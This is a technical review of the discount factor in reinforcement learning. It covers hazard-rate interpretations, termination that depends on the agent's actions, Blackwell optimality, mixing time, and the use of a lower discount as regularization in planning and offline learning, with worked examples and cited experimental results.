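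Giving so much credence to very safe processes makes the expected lifetime infinite, even though a process with any particular positive rate is certain to stop eventually. The weights 1/(1 + 0.1t) add up to about 24 over the first 100 units of time, 46 over the first 1,000 and 69 over the first 10,000, and the sum grows without limit. A steady positive reward therefore has infinite value, which is the problem that discounting was supposed to remove. Schultheis and colleagues prove that bounded rewards give a finite value when α₀ is above 1, and they use only such beliefs in their experiments. In the table's middle case, the weights add up to 20.

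Uncertainty about the risk also gives less support to human-like changes of mind than the formula implies. In the earlier choice between 10 at step 5 and 15 at step 7, where k = 1, the hyperbolic agent abandoned its plan to wait because it restarted its weights at every step. An agent that learns from its own survival keeps to the plan, because at step 5 it estimates its chance of lasting two more steps at 6/8, which makes the later reward worth 11.25. Sozou's argument justifies hyperbolic weights at the start, but it doesn't justify restarting them at every step, since that ignores what the agent has learned by surviving.

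Fedus and colleagues build the unknown risk into an MDP by drawing a new hazard rate at the start of each episode. They show that, for every policy, the expected undiscounted total reward equals the value under the matching discount function. On this view, training with a discount function prepares an agent for risks that may be absent during training. This view also suggests computing hyperbolic values by learning values for many constant discount factors at once and taking a weighted average. Schultheis and colleagues object that the resulting policy does not change with time, so the agent cannot become more patient as it survives. Their method makes both the value and the policy depend on elapsed time.

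### Stopping that depends on what the agent does

In all these models, whether the risk is known or unknown, it is the same whatever the agent does. Dewanto and Gallagher's examples of such a risk are someone shutting down a robot and bad weather causing an engine to fail. They warn that a constant γ may be inaccurate when termination depends on states or actions.

The error can be large. Suppose that at every step an agent chooses between a careful action, which gives a reward of 1 and has a 1% chance of ending the process, and a reckless one, which gives a reward of 2 and has a 10% chance of ending it. The expected total reward is 1/0.01 = 100 if the agent is always careful, but only 2/0.1 = 20 if it is always reckless.

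An agent with a constant γ always chooses the reckless action, whatever γ is. It treats both actions as leading to the same future, so it compares only their immediate rewards, 2 and 1. Measuring the stopping rate does not help, because a designer who watches this agent would find that it stops after 10% of its steps and set γ to 0.9, and the agent would still choose the reckless action. To choose well, it needs a survival probability of 0.99 for the careful action and 0.9 for the reckless one. It can then calculate that a single reckless step gains 1 now but loses an expected 9 in future reward.

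In *Unifying Task Specification in Reinforcement Learning*, White (2016) expresses this by writing the discount as a function γ(s, a, s′) of the current state, the action and the next state. The weight on a later reward is the product of the discounts along the way. In an episodic task, an ordinary step can have a discount of 1, and the step that ends the episode has a discount of 0. White's discount stays between 0 and 1, so it can always serve as a survival probability, whereas Pitis's, which also varies with state and action, can temporarily exceed 1.

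The discount doesn't have to represent a chance of stopping, however. White uses it to divide a taxi's job into parts. The taxi drives around a grid, fetches a passenger and takes them to a destination. It loses 1 per step, except when it successfully picks up or drops off the passenger. It also loses a little for each turn, and twice as much for turning with the passenger aboard. With a discount of 0 at the pickup, the taxi takes the route to the passenger with the fewest turns, but ends up facing the wrong way for the rest of the trip and scores −8 in total. With a discount of 0.1 at the pickup and 0.99 elsewhere, it gives some weight to the second half of the journey, approaches the passenger from a better direction and scores −7.7. In both cases the trip continues after the pickup, and the discount there marks the end of one subtask and sets how much the next one counts.

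White also tried attaching the zero discount to a state, being at the pickup point with the passenger aboard, instead of to the act of picking the passenger up. The taxi then fetched the passenger and drove one square away and back indefinitely. Each time it came back, it triggered a "termination" that removed the rest of the trip's negative rewards from its calculation, so going back looked better than making the delivery.

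In that example, the designer knows where the discounts are. Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, study an agent that has to learn what gets it stopped. Their Termination Markov Decision Process, or TerMDP, adds an observer who can end the episode, such as a passenger in a self-driving car. Each action has a cost to the observer that the agent cannot see. The costs add up, and if their total so far is C, the observer ends the episode at that step with probability

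1 / (1 + e^(b−C))

where b measures the observer's tolerance. With b = 4.6 and no accumulated cost, the chance of termination is about 1% per step, just as with a constant γ of 0.99. A total cost of 2.4 raises the chance to about 10%, and a total of 4.6 raises it to 50%. In the basic model, the observer never forgets, so one bad action shortens the agent's expected future at every later step unless good behaviour, which can have a negative cost, makes up for it.

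Because the risk depends on the whole history, the current state alone no longer determines what happens next. Tennenholtz and colleagues restore the Markov property by including the accumulated cost in the state. Their algorithm, TermPG, estimates the costs with three neural networks, which learn to predict when the observer will intervene from steps both with and without an intervention. It uses the lowest of the three cost estimates to avoid rejecting actions it has barely tried. The predicted chance that the process continues then becomes the discount for that step.

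The researchers tested TermPG in a driving game in which the agent scores by overtaking other cars. In one version, the simulated passenger disliked the car collecting coins, but the agent could learn this only from being stopped. In another, the stops came from a model of human judgement, trained on 512 interruptions by five people who watched recorded driving. The scores below are average rewards over five training runs and exclude any penalties the training method added.

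| Method | Coin version | Human version |
|---|---|---|
| Standard learning that ignores termination | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| The same, with a fixed penalty for being stopped | 5.9 | 7.4 |
| TermPG | 8.7 | 8.3 |
| TermPG without the learned discount | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| TermPG with an extra penalty for estimated costs | 6.0 | 11.8 |

TermPG's lead over the fixed penalty is clear in the coin version, but in the human version it is smaller than the variation between runs. Removing the learned discount is a more direct test, and it lowered the average score in both versions and in all four simplified Atari games that the researchers also tried. The score fell from 8.2 to 0.5 in Breakout, but only from 1.0 to 0.8 in Asterix. The last row's large gain in the human version is harder to explain. If an agent knows its chances of survival, they already account for everything it loses by being stopped, so an extra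 penalty should not raise its total reward. The gain suggests that the learned chances were inaccurate or that the penalty made learning easier in some other way.

Learning methods also need different mathematics when the agent affects how long the process lasts. Policy-gradient methods improve a policy by estimating how a small change to it would change the expected return. If stopping depends on the policy, the change affects the number of rewards as well as their size. *Reinforcement Learning with Random Time Horizons* (2025) derives the gradient formulas for this case.

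Tennenholtz and colleagues stress that avoiding termination and maximising reward are aligned goals, since an agent that lasts longer can collect more. This holds in their model, where rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent can last longer only by behaving as the observer wants, but it can fail when rewards are negative. For example, subtracting 3 from the rewards for both the careful and reckless actions leaves the gap between them unchanged. Always being careful now earns −2/0.01 = −200 and always being reckless earns −1/0.1 = −10, so the agent does better by getting itself stopped sooner.

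Under a constant γ, the same subtraction would lower the value of every policy by 3/(1−γ) and change no decision. Once actions affect survival, the level of the rewards matters as well as the differences between them, because it determines whether another step is worth having. An agent that can influence its own stopping therefore has to decide how long to keep going, a decision that is absent from the problem when γ is constant. If the agent's actions can influence whether a person switches it off, that influence is part of the decision too.

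## Since 1957: discounting as a mathematical convenience

People set γ below 1 in many problems that involve neither an impatient owner nor a real risk of stopping, because it makes the calculation easier. Dewanto and Gallagher trace this habit to the early years of dynamic programming, which computes each state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. Richard Bellman studied the discounted sum in 1957. Ronald Howard avoided infinite totals in 1960 by using the average reward, and in 1962 David Blackwell returned to discounting and looked for policies that stay optimal as γ approaches 1.

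### What γ buys in each update

Value iteration, a standard method of dynamic programming, starts with a guess at the value of every state and repeatedly improves all the guesses with the same rule:

new V(s) = the maximum over actions a of R(s,a) + γ · E[V(s′)]

Suppose two people guess the value of each state, and their guesses differ by at most 10 in any state. After one update with γ = 0.9, their guesses differ by at most 9. Both people use the same rewards and transition probabilities, so they can disagree only about the value of the next state, which the update multiplies by γ. Neither averaging over next states nor picking the best action can widen the largest gap.

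If one of the two people starts from the true values, which the update leaves unchanged, the other's error is at most 9 after one update, 8.1 after two, and so on towards zero. Mathematicians call such an update a contraction. It has exactly one solution, and repeated updates converge to it from any starting guess.

How fast this happens depends on γ. Cutting the error a thousandfold can take ln(1000)/(−ln γ) updates, which is about 66 at γ = 0.9, 687 at γ = 0.99 and 6,904 at γ = 0.999.

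The guarantee no longer holds at γ = 1. If two states, A and B, always lead to each other and give no rewards, both true values are 0. If the guesses start at 1 for A and 0 for B, every undiscounted update swaps them, so they never settle. Guesses of 5 for both states stay at 5. With γ = 0.9, both sets of guesses shrink toward 0.

Grand-Clément and Petrik (2023), in *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs*, add that the average reward can jump when a policy barely changes. For example, an agent might earn 1 per step until it slips into a state with no reward and no exit. Its average reward is 1 if it never slips, but 0 if it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of slipping at each step, because it is certain to slip eventually. The same change lowers its discounted value at γ = 0.99 only from 100 to about 99. Methods that improve a policy through many small adjustments rely on each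 adjustment changing the policy's value only slightly.

Most algorithms for average reward also assume something about the MDP's structure, commonly that under any policy the agent ends up circulating among a single set of states wherever it starts. Checking this is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for every large MDP. Discounted methods don't need the assumption.

### When the approximation picks the right policy

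If γ is only a convenience, the designer's real objective is undiscounted, and the best policy for the discounted problem may not be the best for that objective. Blackwell addressed this problem by proving that every finite MDP has at least one Blackwell-optimal policy, meaning a policy that is optimal for every discount factor close enough to 1.

In the proof, the values of the states under a fixed policy solve a set of linear equations in which γ appears as a coefficient, so each value is a ratio of two polynomials in γ. The difference between two policies' values is also such a ratio, so it is either zero for every γ or zero at only finitely many points. Because a finite MDP has finitely many deterministic policies, there is a threshold below 1 such that their ranking is the same for every γ between that threshold and 1.

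*Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026) notes that, by the same reasoning, the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 splits into finitely many intervals, each with its own optimal policy. The earlier problem with three exits has three such intervals.

Every Blackwell-optimal policy also maximises average reward, but the reverse is not true. Dewanto and Gallagher's example is an episodic task in which the agent finishes in a permanent state with zero reward. All policies then have an average reward of 0, so good and bad policies can be distinguished by Blackwell optimality but not by average reward. Blackwell optimality can even rank policies with equal total reward. If one route gives a reward of 2 now and another gives 1 now and 1 on the next step, both total 2, but the first has the higher discounted return for every γ below 1. Blackwell optimality thus still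 favours sooner rewards, but only when totals are tied.

Grand-Clément and Petrik define the Blackwell discount factor as the threshold above which *every* optimal policy for the discounted problem is Blackwell-optimal. In the two-loop example it is 0.841. They stress the word "every" because earlier authors had often used a weaker threshold, the point from which one particular Blackwell-optimal policy stays optimal. Their counterexample has three actions:

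- The first pays 1 immediately.
- The second pays nothing now, then 6, then −8, for a return of 6γ − 8γ².
- The third pays nothing now, then 8/3, then −16/9, for a return of (8/3)γ − (16/9)γ².

The first action is best up to γ = 1/4, the second between 1/4 and 1/2, and the first again from 1/2 on. But at exactly γ = 3/4 the third action ties with the first, at a return of 1, so the Blackwell discount factor is 3/4 rather than 1/2. A program that solves the problem at γ = 3/4 may therefore choose the third action, whose undiscounted total is only 8/9.

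A tie at a single point poses little danger in practice. Their other construction is more troubling for anyone who tunes γ by trial. They show how to choose rewards in an MDP with two policies so that the better policy alternates at any chosen list of discount factors. Getting the same policy at 0.9, 0.95 and 0.99 therefore doesn't prove that it is still the best at 0.999.

### How high is high enough

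In the two-loop example, longer loops raise the threshold. If both loops take n steps instead of five and the reward of 2 still comes on the last step, the threshold is 2^(−1/(n−1)).

| Steps per loop | Blackwell discount factor | Effective horizon at the threshold | Updates to cut an error a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.841 | about 6 | 40 |
| 100 | 0.993 | about 143 | 987 |
| 1,000 | 0.9993 | about 1,442 | 9,956 |

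No single γ below 1 is safe for all problems, because a long enough loop raises the threshold above it. An agent whose γ is below the threshold earns half the average reward it could have, however long the loops are. For a finite set of problems, *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025) points out that the highest threshold is still below 1, so any γ between that threshold and 1 works, at least in principle. For loops of up to 1,000 steps, 0.9994 is enough.

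That requires knowing the thresholds. Dewanto and Gallagher measured a threshold of about 0.83 in a small grid-navigation task, using Q-learning, which learns the values of actions from experience. Discount factors below the threshold led to worse policies, and those above it slowed learning. In the three families of environments they examined, the threshold changed with the number of states and a constant in the reward function, so a γ tuned on one version of a task may be too low for another.

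Grand-Clément and Petrik bound the threshold using the size of the problem, for any finite MDP whose rewards and probabilities are fractions. They treat the threshold as a root of a polynomial that also has a root at 1, and use a theorem on how close two roots can be. The resulting bound is extremely conservative. For the five-step loops, which have nine states in total, it shows only that the threshold is below 1 − 10⁻¹³².

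In *Sharper bounds on the thresholds for sensitive and Blackwell optimality*, Allamigeon, Gaubert and colleagues (2026) prove a much tighter bound by comparing only policies that differ in a single state, which gives polynomials of lower degree with smaller coefficients. For the same nine states, their general formula guarantees that an effective horizon of 2,017 steps is enough, although the true requirement is about six. If the designer cares only about average reward and nothing in the environment is random, their bound drops to 961 steps and grows roughly with the cube of the number of states.

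With random transitions, the requirement itself can be enormous, not just the bound on it. Allamigeon and colleagues construct an MDP that amounts to a lottery. The agent can stay where it is and earn nothing, or take a reward of −1 to start a run of coin flips. If it wins 20 flips in a row, it earns 1 per step forever. If it loses a flip, it returns to the start. The MDP has only 21 states, but playing is worthwhile only when the effective horizon exceeds about a million steps, so an agent with γ = 0.99999 never plays.

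Under the average-reward criterion, the agent should play, since it will eventually win and earn 1 per step from then on. But it will first lose reward on about a million attempts, on average. Few designers would want that from a real system, so a threshold this close to 1 may be as much a reason to doubt the undiscounted objective as to raise γ.

A γ below the threshold can also be nearly harmless. If the right loop in the five-step example gave a reward of 1.01 instead of 2, the threshold would be 0.9975, but an agent that went left would lose only about 1% of its average reward. The Blackwell discount factor marks only where the best policy changes, so the designer also needs to know how much reward the wrong policy would lose.

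### Mixing time and the reward lost

That loss depends on how quickly the effect of the starting state fades. For example, a machine earns 1 on each day it works. A working machine breaks overnight with probability 0.1, and a broken one is back in service the next day with probability 0.3. In the long run the machine works on 75% of days, so its average reward is 0.75 per day. The shares of 75% working and 25% broken are the stationary distribution. They stay the same because 7.5% of days end with a breakdown and 7.5% with a repair.

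A machine that works today will work tomorrow with probability 0.9, in two days with probability 0.84, and in three days with probability 0.804. The gap between this probability and its long-run value of 0.75 shrinks to 60% of its size each day. The mixing time is, loosely, the time constant of this decay, which here is about two days. If the daily probabilities of breakdown and repair were both ten times smaller, the machine would still work on 75% of days, but the gap would shrink to only 96% of its size each day and the mixing time would be about 24 days.

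Kakade (2001), in *Optimizing Average Reward Using Discounted Rewards*, used this idea to bound the average reward of the policy found by planning with γ. The bound depends on how γ compares with the mixing time. A simple argument gives a similar bound.

Multiplying discounted values by 1−γ puts them on the same scale as average reward. The average of a policy's scaled values over its own stationary distribution is exactly its average reward, because a policy started from that distribution has the same expected reward at every step. The policy that is optimal for γ has at least as high a discounted value in every state as the policy with the highest average reward. Its average reward therefore falls short of the highest by no more than the other policy's lowest scaled value does.

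The machine's worst state is being broken. Under the maintenance policy with the highest average reward, the shortfall is 0.75 · (1−γ)/(1−γλ), where λ is the daily shrinkage factor, either 0.6 or 0.96.

| γ | Largest possible loss, mixing time of 2 days | Largest possible loss, mixing time of 24 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.163 | 0.551 |
| 0.99 | 0.018 | 0.151 |
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.018 |

At γ = 0.9, the effective horizon is 10 days. This is several times the shorter mixing time but less than half the longer one. When the mixing time is the longer one, an agent that plans with γ could lose most of the average reward of 0.75.

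These are worst cases. The argument applies even to the two loops, which never mix because an agent on a five-step loop returns to the start every fifth step. At γ = 0.8, the argument gives a maximum loss of 0.30 in average reward, and the agent actually loses 0.20. At γ = 0.9, the maximum is 0.19, and the agent loses nothing.

### Trading bias for variance

Besides making exact calculations easier, γ can help an agent that has to learn from noisy experience. In *Infinite-Horizon Policy-Gradient Estimation*, Baxter and Bartlett (2001) set out to maximise average reward, with no discount in the objective. To do this, they need the gradient, which is the direction in which to adjust the policy's parameters to raise the average reward.

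Their method, GPOMDP, estimates this direction from a single long run. After each action, it computes the change to the parameters that would have made that action more likely. It multiplies a running total of these changes by γ (β in their notation) and adds the new one, so older actions count less. When a reward arrives, the method multiplies it by the running total, which gives an action k steps back a weight of γ^k. The estimate is the average of these products over the run.

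If credit did not fade over time, every earlier action would get credit for each reward, including thousands of actions that had nothing to do with it. The irrelevant credit cancels out on average but adds a lot of noise to any one estimate. Rapid fading reduces the noise but leaves out the delayed effects of actions. This biases the estimate, so even with unlimited data it settles on a somewhat wrong direction.

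A companion paper by Baxter, Bartlett and Lex Weaver, *Experiments with Infinite-Horizon, Policy-Gradient Estimation* (2001), says that the bias is proportional to the mixing time multiplied by 1−γ, and the variance to 1/(1−γ)². Raising γ from 0.9 to 0.99 would cut the bias to a tenth and multiply the variance by 100. In Baxter and Bartlett's own rough estimate, the variance grows as 1/(1−γ), so the same change would multiply it by only 10. Under either estimate, a process that mixes quickly can use a lower γ and needs less data.

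An unbiased alternative resets the running total whenever the process returns to a chosen state. In a large problem such returns may be very rare, and an agent that observes only part of its surroundings may not know when one has happened. Discounting avoids both difficulties and needs little memory. However, the right γ depends on the mixing time, which Baxter and Bartlett acknowledge in *Reinforcement Learning in POMDP's via Direct Gradient Ascent* is generally unknown. They present their result more as a way to understand what γ does than as a method for choosing it.

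Following a biased gradient could lead to a poor policy. Kakade showed that the biased gradient is the exact gradient of a related discounted problem, and used this to prove a lower bound on the performance of the policies it leads to.

### The early case for dropping γ

If average reward is the aim, one could also optimise it directly. Anton Schwartz argued for this in 1993. Sridhar Mahadevan compared it with discounting experimentally in 1994 and examined more refined undiscounted criteria in 1996. Dewanto and Gallagher, who build on the work of both, credit Schwartz with pointing out that researchers train agents on discounted reward but usually judge them by undiscounted reward.

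They also credit him with suggesting that average-reward methods could learn faster. The machine with the two-day mixing time shows why this is plausible. At γ = 0.99, its discounted value is about 75.6 when it works and 73.2 when it is broken. Both values are close to 75, which is the average reward of 0.75 multiplied by 100. Only the difference of about 2.5 could affect a decision, and it stays about the same at γ = 0.999, where the values are near 750. A discounted learner has to estimate the large common part of these values separately for each state, while an average-reward learner estimates 0.75 once and then learns the differences.

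The saving depends on the average reward being the same from every state. If an early choice leads irreversibly to one of two regions with different average rewards, a single estimate can't match both. An average-reward learner then has to learn which states belong to which region, whereas a discounted learner can use the same update everywhere.

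## Since 2008: planning with a shorter horizon than the one that counts

A lower γ makes a calculation converge faster. Petrik and Scherrer (2008), in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor*, found that it can also, surprisingly, produce a better policy in the video game Tetris. Tetris has too many positions to list their values in a table, so they used a version of value iteration that estimates each value from a formula with a few adjustable weights. They scored each policy by the number of lines it cleared in a game, where a late line counts as much as an early one, so the natural discount factor is 1. Planning with γ = 1 cleared about 4,000 lines per game, while planning with γ between 0.84 and 0.88 cleared a little over 20,000. The best earlier results with methods of this kind were about 6,000.

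A Tetris piece fills four squares and a line has ten, so clearing a line takes 2.5 pieces on average. At γ = 0.86 the effective horizon is about seven pieces, or three lines. An agent that looked about that far ahead played games that lasted about 50,000 pieces.

Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, named the two discount factors. The evaluation discount is part of the problem and defines how well the agent has done. The algorithm plans or learns with the guidance discount, which the designer can change. In Tetris, the evaluation discount is 1 and the best guidance discount was about 0.86. Below, γ_eval is the evaluation discount and γ is the guidance discount.

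### Why the Tetris result is hard to explain

Petrik and Scherrer split the reward lost into two parts. The first is the loss from using the wrong discount factor, which is at most

(1/(1−γ_eval) − 1/(1−γ)) · R_max

The first part of the loss is the gap between the two effective horizons, multiplied by the largest reward. The second part comes from the approximate formula and has a standard bound of 2γε/(1−γ)³ · R_max, where ε is the largest error in a single update as a share of the largest possible return. Lowering γ increases the first part and reduces the second.

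In their example, γ_eval is 0.9, ε is 0.01 and rewards go up to 10. The sum of the two bounds is lowest at a γ of about 0.77, where it is 69. At γ = 0.9 it is 180. But no policy in this problem can earn more than 100, so a bound of 180 is uninformative, and comparing the sums gives little evidence about which γ would do better. Petrik and Scherrer make the same criticism of the standard bound. They prove that the true approximation error, like the discount error, grows no faster than 1/(1−γ) as γ approaches 1, so lowering γ does not necessarily reduce the total error.

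Their second explanation is that rewards in Tetris are sparse. The agent gets a reward only when it clears a line, but the formula can be wrong about every position, so discounting should remove more error than reward. This is plausible, but the refined bounds give it limited support. In the worked case with γ_eval = 0.99, they predict a benefit only when ε is at least 0.4, and a formula that gives every position the same value already achieves ε = 0.5. The theory therefore only partly accounts for the fivefold improvement.

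### Learning a model from too little data

Jiang and colleagues studied a cleaner case, in which the agent can plan perfectly but has to estimate from experience how the world works. Suppose an agent with γ_eval = 0.99 chooses between two actions. The first gives a reward of 1 now, the second gives no immediate reward, and both lead to equally valuable futures. The agent doesn't know the futures are equal. It only has an estimate of each one's value, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1.

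If the agent plans with γ = 0.99, it picks the wrong action 24% of the time, because the errors often outweigh the known difference of 1. Planning with γ = 0.5 halves both the futures and the errors, and the agent picks the wrong action only 8% of the time. If the second action's future is really worth 2 more, however, the second action is better. The agent then picks it 76% of the time with γ = 0.99 but only half the time with γ = 0.5, because the lower γ shrinks a real difference as well as the errors.

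The theorem of Jiang and colleagues puts this trade-off into a bound. The agent observes n random outcomes of every action in every state, builds a model from them, and follows the policy that is best in that model under γ. The rewards are known and lie between 0 and R_max. The planning loss is the value this policy gives up in the real environment, measured with γ_eval from the state where the loss is largest. With probability at least 1−δ, the loss is no more than

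(γ_eval − γ)/((1−γ_eval)(1−γ)) · R_max + 2R_max/(1−γ)² · √( ln(2|S||A||Π|/δ) / 2n )

The first term is the bias from a short horizon. It is the same gap between effective horizons that Petrik and Scherrer found, written as one fraction. With γ_eval = 0.99 and rewards up to 1, it is 90 at γ = 0.9 and 0 at γ = 0.99. If the model were exact, this would be the only possible loss, and shortening the horizon could never help. *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning* (Jiang, Singh and Tewari, 2016) studies the case of an exact model and identifies features of the rewards and transitions that keep the loss small.

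The second term is the estimation error. It has several parts:

- One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the size of the quantities that the agent estimates. A return can be as large as R_max/(1−γ), and the sampling error grows with it.
- The other factor of 1/(1−γ) arises because the agent uses the faulty model again at every step it looks ahead.
- The factor of 2 covers two mistakes at once, since the agent may overrate the policy it picks and underrate the one it should have picked.
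- The n under the root means that four times as much data halves the term.
- |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of candidate policies. The more estimates there are, the likelier it is that one of them is badly wrong by chance.

The candidates are the policies that would be optimal under *some* set of transition probabilities, given the known rewards. At γ = 0, the only candidate is the policy that takes the largest immediate reward in every state, provided no state has a tie for the largest. Raising γ can add candidates but never removes any. To prove this, Jiang and colleagues take a world in which some policy is optimal at the lower γ and slow it down by giving every action an extra chance of leaving the agent where it is. An agent with the higher γ ranks all policies in the slower world as an agent with the lower γ ranks them in the original, so the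 policy is still a candidate. For γ close enough to 1, there are at least |A|^(|S|−2) candidates, as long as the highest available reward differs between states. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies.

On this view, planning can overfit, much as a statistician who tries too many models on too little data picks one that fits the noise. A low guidance discount reduces this risk by leaving the agent fewer policies to choose from.

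The bound is too loose for its numerical values to be useful. For ten states, two actions, rewards up to 1, γ_eval = 0.99 and δ = 0.05, and counting all 1,024 policies as candidates, it is lowest at γ = 0.9 only when the agent has about 11,000 samples of every action in every state. Even then it allows a loss of 95 out of a possible 100. The bound is useful for showing how the planning horizon should change with the amount of data. If we ignore the small changes in the logarithm, the horizon that minimises the bound grows with the square root of n, so four times the data justifies planning twice as far ahead, up to the evaluation horizon.

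### What the experiments found

Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random MDPs of this size, with γ_eval = 0.99. In each state, each action could lead to five of the ten states. For every MDP they drew 1,000 datasets at each of four sizes, from 5 to 50 runs of ten random actions. They then planned with values of γ from 0 to 0.99 and measured the loss in the true environment.

The best guidance discount rose with the amount of data, on average and in almost every individual MDP, but stayed far below the evaluation discount of 0.99. Even with 50 runs, the average was under about 0.65, which gives an effective horizon of less than three steps, compared with an evaluation horizon of 100. The largest datasets held about 25 samples per state and action. At that size the theoretical bound is lowest at γ = 0, so the theory predicts the trend correctly but puts the best discount much too low.

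Random MDPs also suit short-sighted planning. When an action can lead to half of all states, the effects of any choice fade within a few steps, so the mixing time is short and an agent loses little by ignoring the far future. In an environment where a single early decision matters for hundreds of steps, planning with γ = 0.65 would greatly reduce the agent's performance, however little data it had.

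A second experiment used a planner called UCT, which has an accurate simulator but can try only a limited number of simulated futures before each move. The task, RockSample, usually lasts hundreds of steps. Jiang and colleagues gave the planner 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulated futures per decision and varied the length of each one, up to 20 steps. An intermediate length always scored highest, and the best length grew with the number of simulations. An agent that knows the rules perfectly can therefore still benefit from a shorter horizon if it doesn't have time to make full use of that knowledge.

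In a real application nobody can measure the loss in the true environment, so the designer needs another way to choose γ. Jiang and colleagues tried cross-validation, which means planning with part of the data and testing the policy in a model built from the rest. Across 10,000 random MDPs, this came close to the best fixed γ for every dataset size, which no single value of γ did. They warn, however, that a model built from a small test set looks less random than the true environment, which can make a short-sighted policy look better than it is.

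### A lower γ as a penalty on large values

Many learning methods never build a model. Temporal-difference learning, or TD learning, adjusts the value estimate of a state after every step, towards the reward received plus γ times the estimate for the next state. Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, show what lowering γ does to this rule. The size of each adjustment is proportional to the TD error, which one can rewrite as

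r + γV(s′) − V(s) = (γ/γ_eval) · [ (γ_eval/γ)·r + γ_eval·V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_eval−γ)/γ)·V(s) ]

The left side is the error with the guidance discount. The first three terms in the square brackets are the error with the evaluation discount and slightly larger rewards. The last term pulls the estimate towards zero in proportion to the estimate's size. A penalty of λV(s)² would produce the same pull if λ = (γ_eval−γ)/2γ. The factor in front only changes the learning rate. TD learning with a low γ therefore produces the same sequence of estimates as TD learning with a high γ plus this penalty.

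With γ_eval = 0.99 and γ = 0.9, the penalised version multiplies rewards by 1.1, and its pull towards zero is 0.1 times the current value. A state that gives a reward of 1 at every step forever is worth 100 under γ_eval and 10 under γ. In the penalised version, learning stops when 1.1 + 0.99V − V − 0.1V = 0, which also gives V = 10.

Statisticians call this kind of penalty regularization and use it to keep a model from fitting noise. A common form, L2 regularization, penalises the squares of the model's parameters. Unlike L2 regularization, the penalty implicit in a low γ applies each time the agent's data include a state, so it falls most heavily on the states the agent has seen most, and a state missing from the data gets no penalty. Amit and colleagues predicted that a low γ would help less when the data cover the states unevenly.

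They tested this on random 4×4 grids with γ_eval = 0.99, mostly by measuring how close the estimated values came to the true ones. Lowering γ reduced the error substantially when data were scarce. It helped less when the data were far from uniform, as predicted, and more when the process mixed slowly. Slow mixing is an odd case, because it is also where a low γ introduces the most bias. Their explanation is that a short record of a slowly mixing process covers only a corner of the state space, so the estimates are noisier and need more regularization. (One remark in the paper's discussion of earlier work links the benefit to fast mixing instead, but the experiments and the closing advice both point to slow mixing.)

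Amit and colleagues also trained simulated robots for at most 200,000 steps, a small number for such tasks, and scored them by total undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps, the best γ was around 0.99. With fewer steps, lower values generally did better, and they give the example of 0.8 for a four-legged robot called Ant. Results varied widely between robots.

On the grids, L2 regularization with a high γ worked about as well as a low γ. On the robots, each method did better in some of the comparisons. A short horizon is therefore one of several remedies for overfitting. A designer who wants the agent to consider distant rewards can often regularize in another way instead of lowering γ.

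### Fixed datasets and unwanted side effects

The danger of overfitting is greatest in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns from a fixed record of someone else's behaviour and can't try actions itself. If the record has few examples of an action, the agent may badly overrate that action and have no way to test its estimate. Offline methods usually include a safeguard, such as a penalty for departing from the recorded behaviour.

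Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a lower γ helps on top of such safeguards. They added 0 to 100 fragments of random behaviour to 50 recordings of moderately skilled simulated robots. The table gives scores for one method, TD3+BC, on a scale where 100 is roughly expert level. Each score is the average of three training runs.

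| Robot and number of random fragments | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|
| Walker, 0 | 62.0 | 52.2 |
| Walker, 100 | 2.1 | 46.6 |
| Hopper, 0 | 52.5 | 51.0 |
| Hopper, 100 | 1.5 | 46.3 |
| Half-cheetah, 0 | 45.3 | 46.9 |
| Half-cheetah, 100 | 47.3 | 46.1 |

For the walker and the hopper, the lower γ reduced performance when the data were clean but prevented a collapse when they were noisy. It made almost no difference for the half-cheetah, though with another method, COMBO, it made the half-cheetah slightly worse at every noise level. Hu and colleagues also varied the number of good recordings and found that the best γ rose as the dataset grew, as Jiang and colleagues had found for random MDPs.

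They also found that lowering γ could greatly raise scores when they removed the other safeguards. On a task in which a robot hand twirls a pen, an agent trained with γ = 0.99 scored 3.6 and one trained with 0.95 scored 97.1. For opening a door, the scores were 2.2 with 0.99 and 106.4 with 0.9. Scores for moving a ball to a target stayed near zero either way.

Hu and colleagues explain this second effect as pessimism. Suppose that at every step there is a probability ε that an adversary moves the agent to whichever state is worst for it. If V_worst is the value of that state, the value of an action is

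R + γ_eval·[ (1−ε)·E[V(s′)] + ε·V_worst ] = R + (1−ε)·γ_eval·E[V(s′)] + a constant

The constant is the same for every action in every state, so it can't affect which policy is best. Dropping it leaves an ordinary problem with a discount of (1−ε)·γ_eval. Planning with a discount of 0.95 instead of 0.99 is therefore equivalent to assuming a 4% risk of disaster at every step. This resembles the reading of γ as a survival probability, except that nobody believes the risk is real, and the agent acts as if it were because its knowledge is poor.

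*Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that the same algebra works if the agent lands in a random state instead of the worst one. In *The Unintended Consequences of Discount Regularization*, Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues (2023) use it to criticize planning with a low γ. A low γ, usually described as making the agent ignore delayed effects, produces the same policy as keeping the high γ and blending the estimated transition probabilities with a single guess that is identical for every state and action. With 0.9 in place of 0.99, that guess has a weight of 1 in 11 for every state and action.

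A uniform weight works poorly when data are uneven. The guess acts like a set of imaginary observations added to the real ones. To have a weight of 1 in 11, it must count as 1 imaginary observation for an action the agent has tried 10 times and as 100 for an action it has tried 1,000 times, even though the second estimate needs less correction. *Rethinking Discount Regularization* (Rathnam, Parbhoo and colleagues, 2024) describes this effect as a prior that regularizes most strongly where there are the most data. The penalty that Amit and colleagues derived for TD learning has the same defect, since it also falls on the states the agent visits most.

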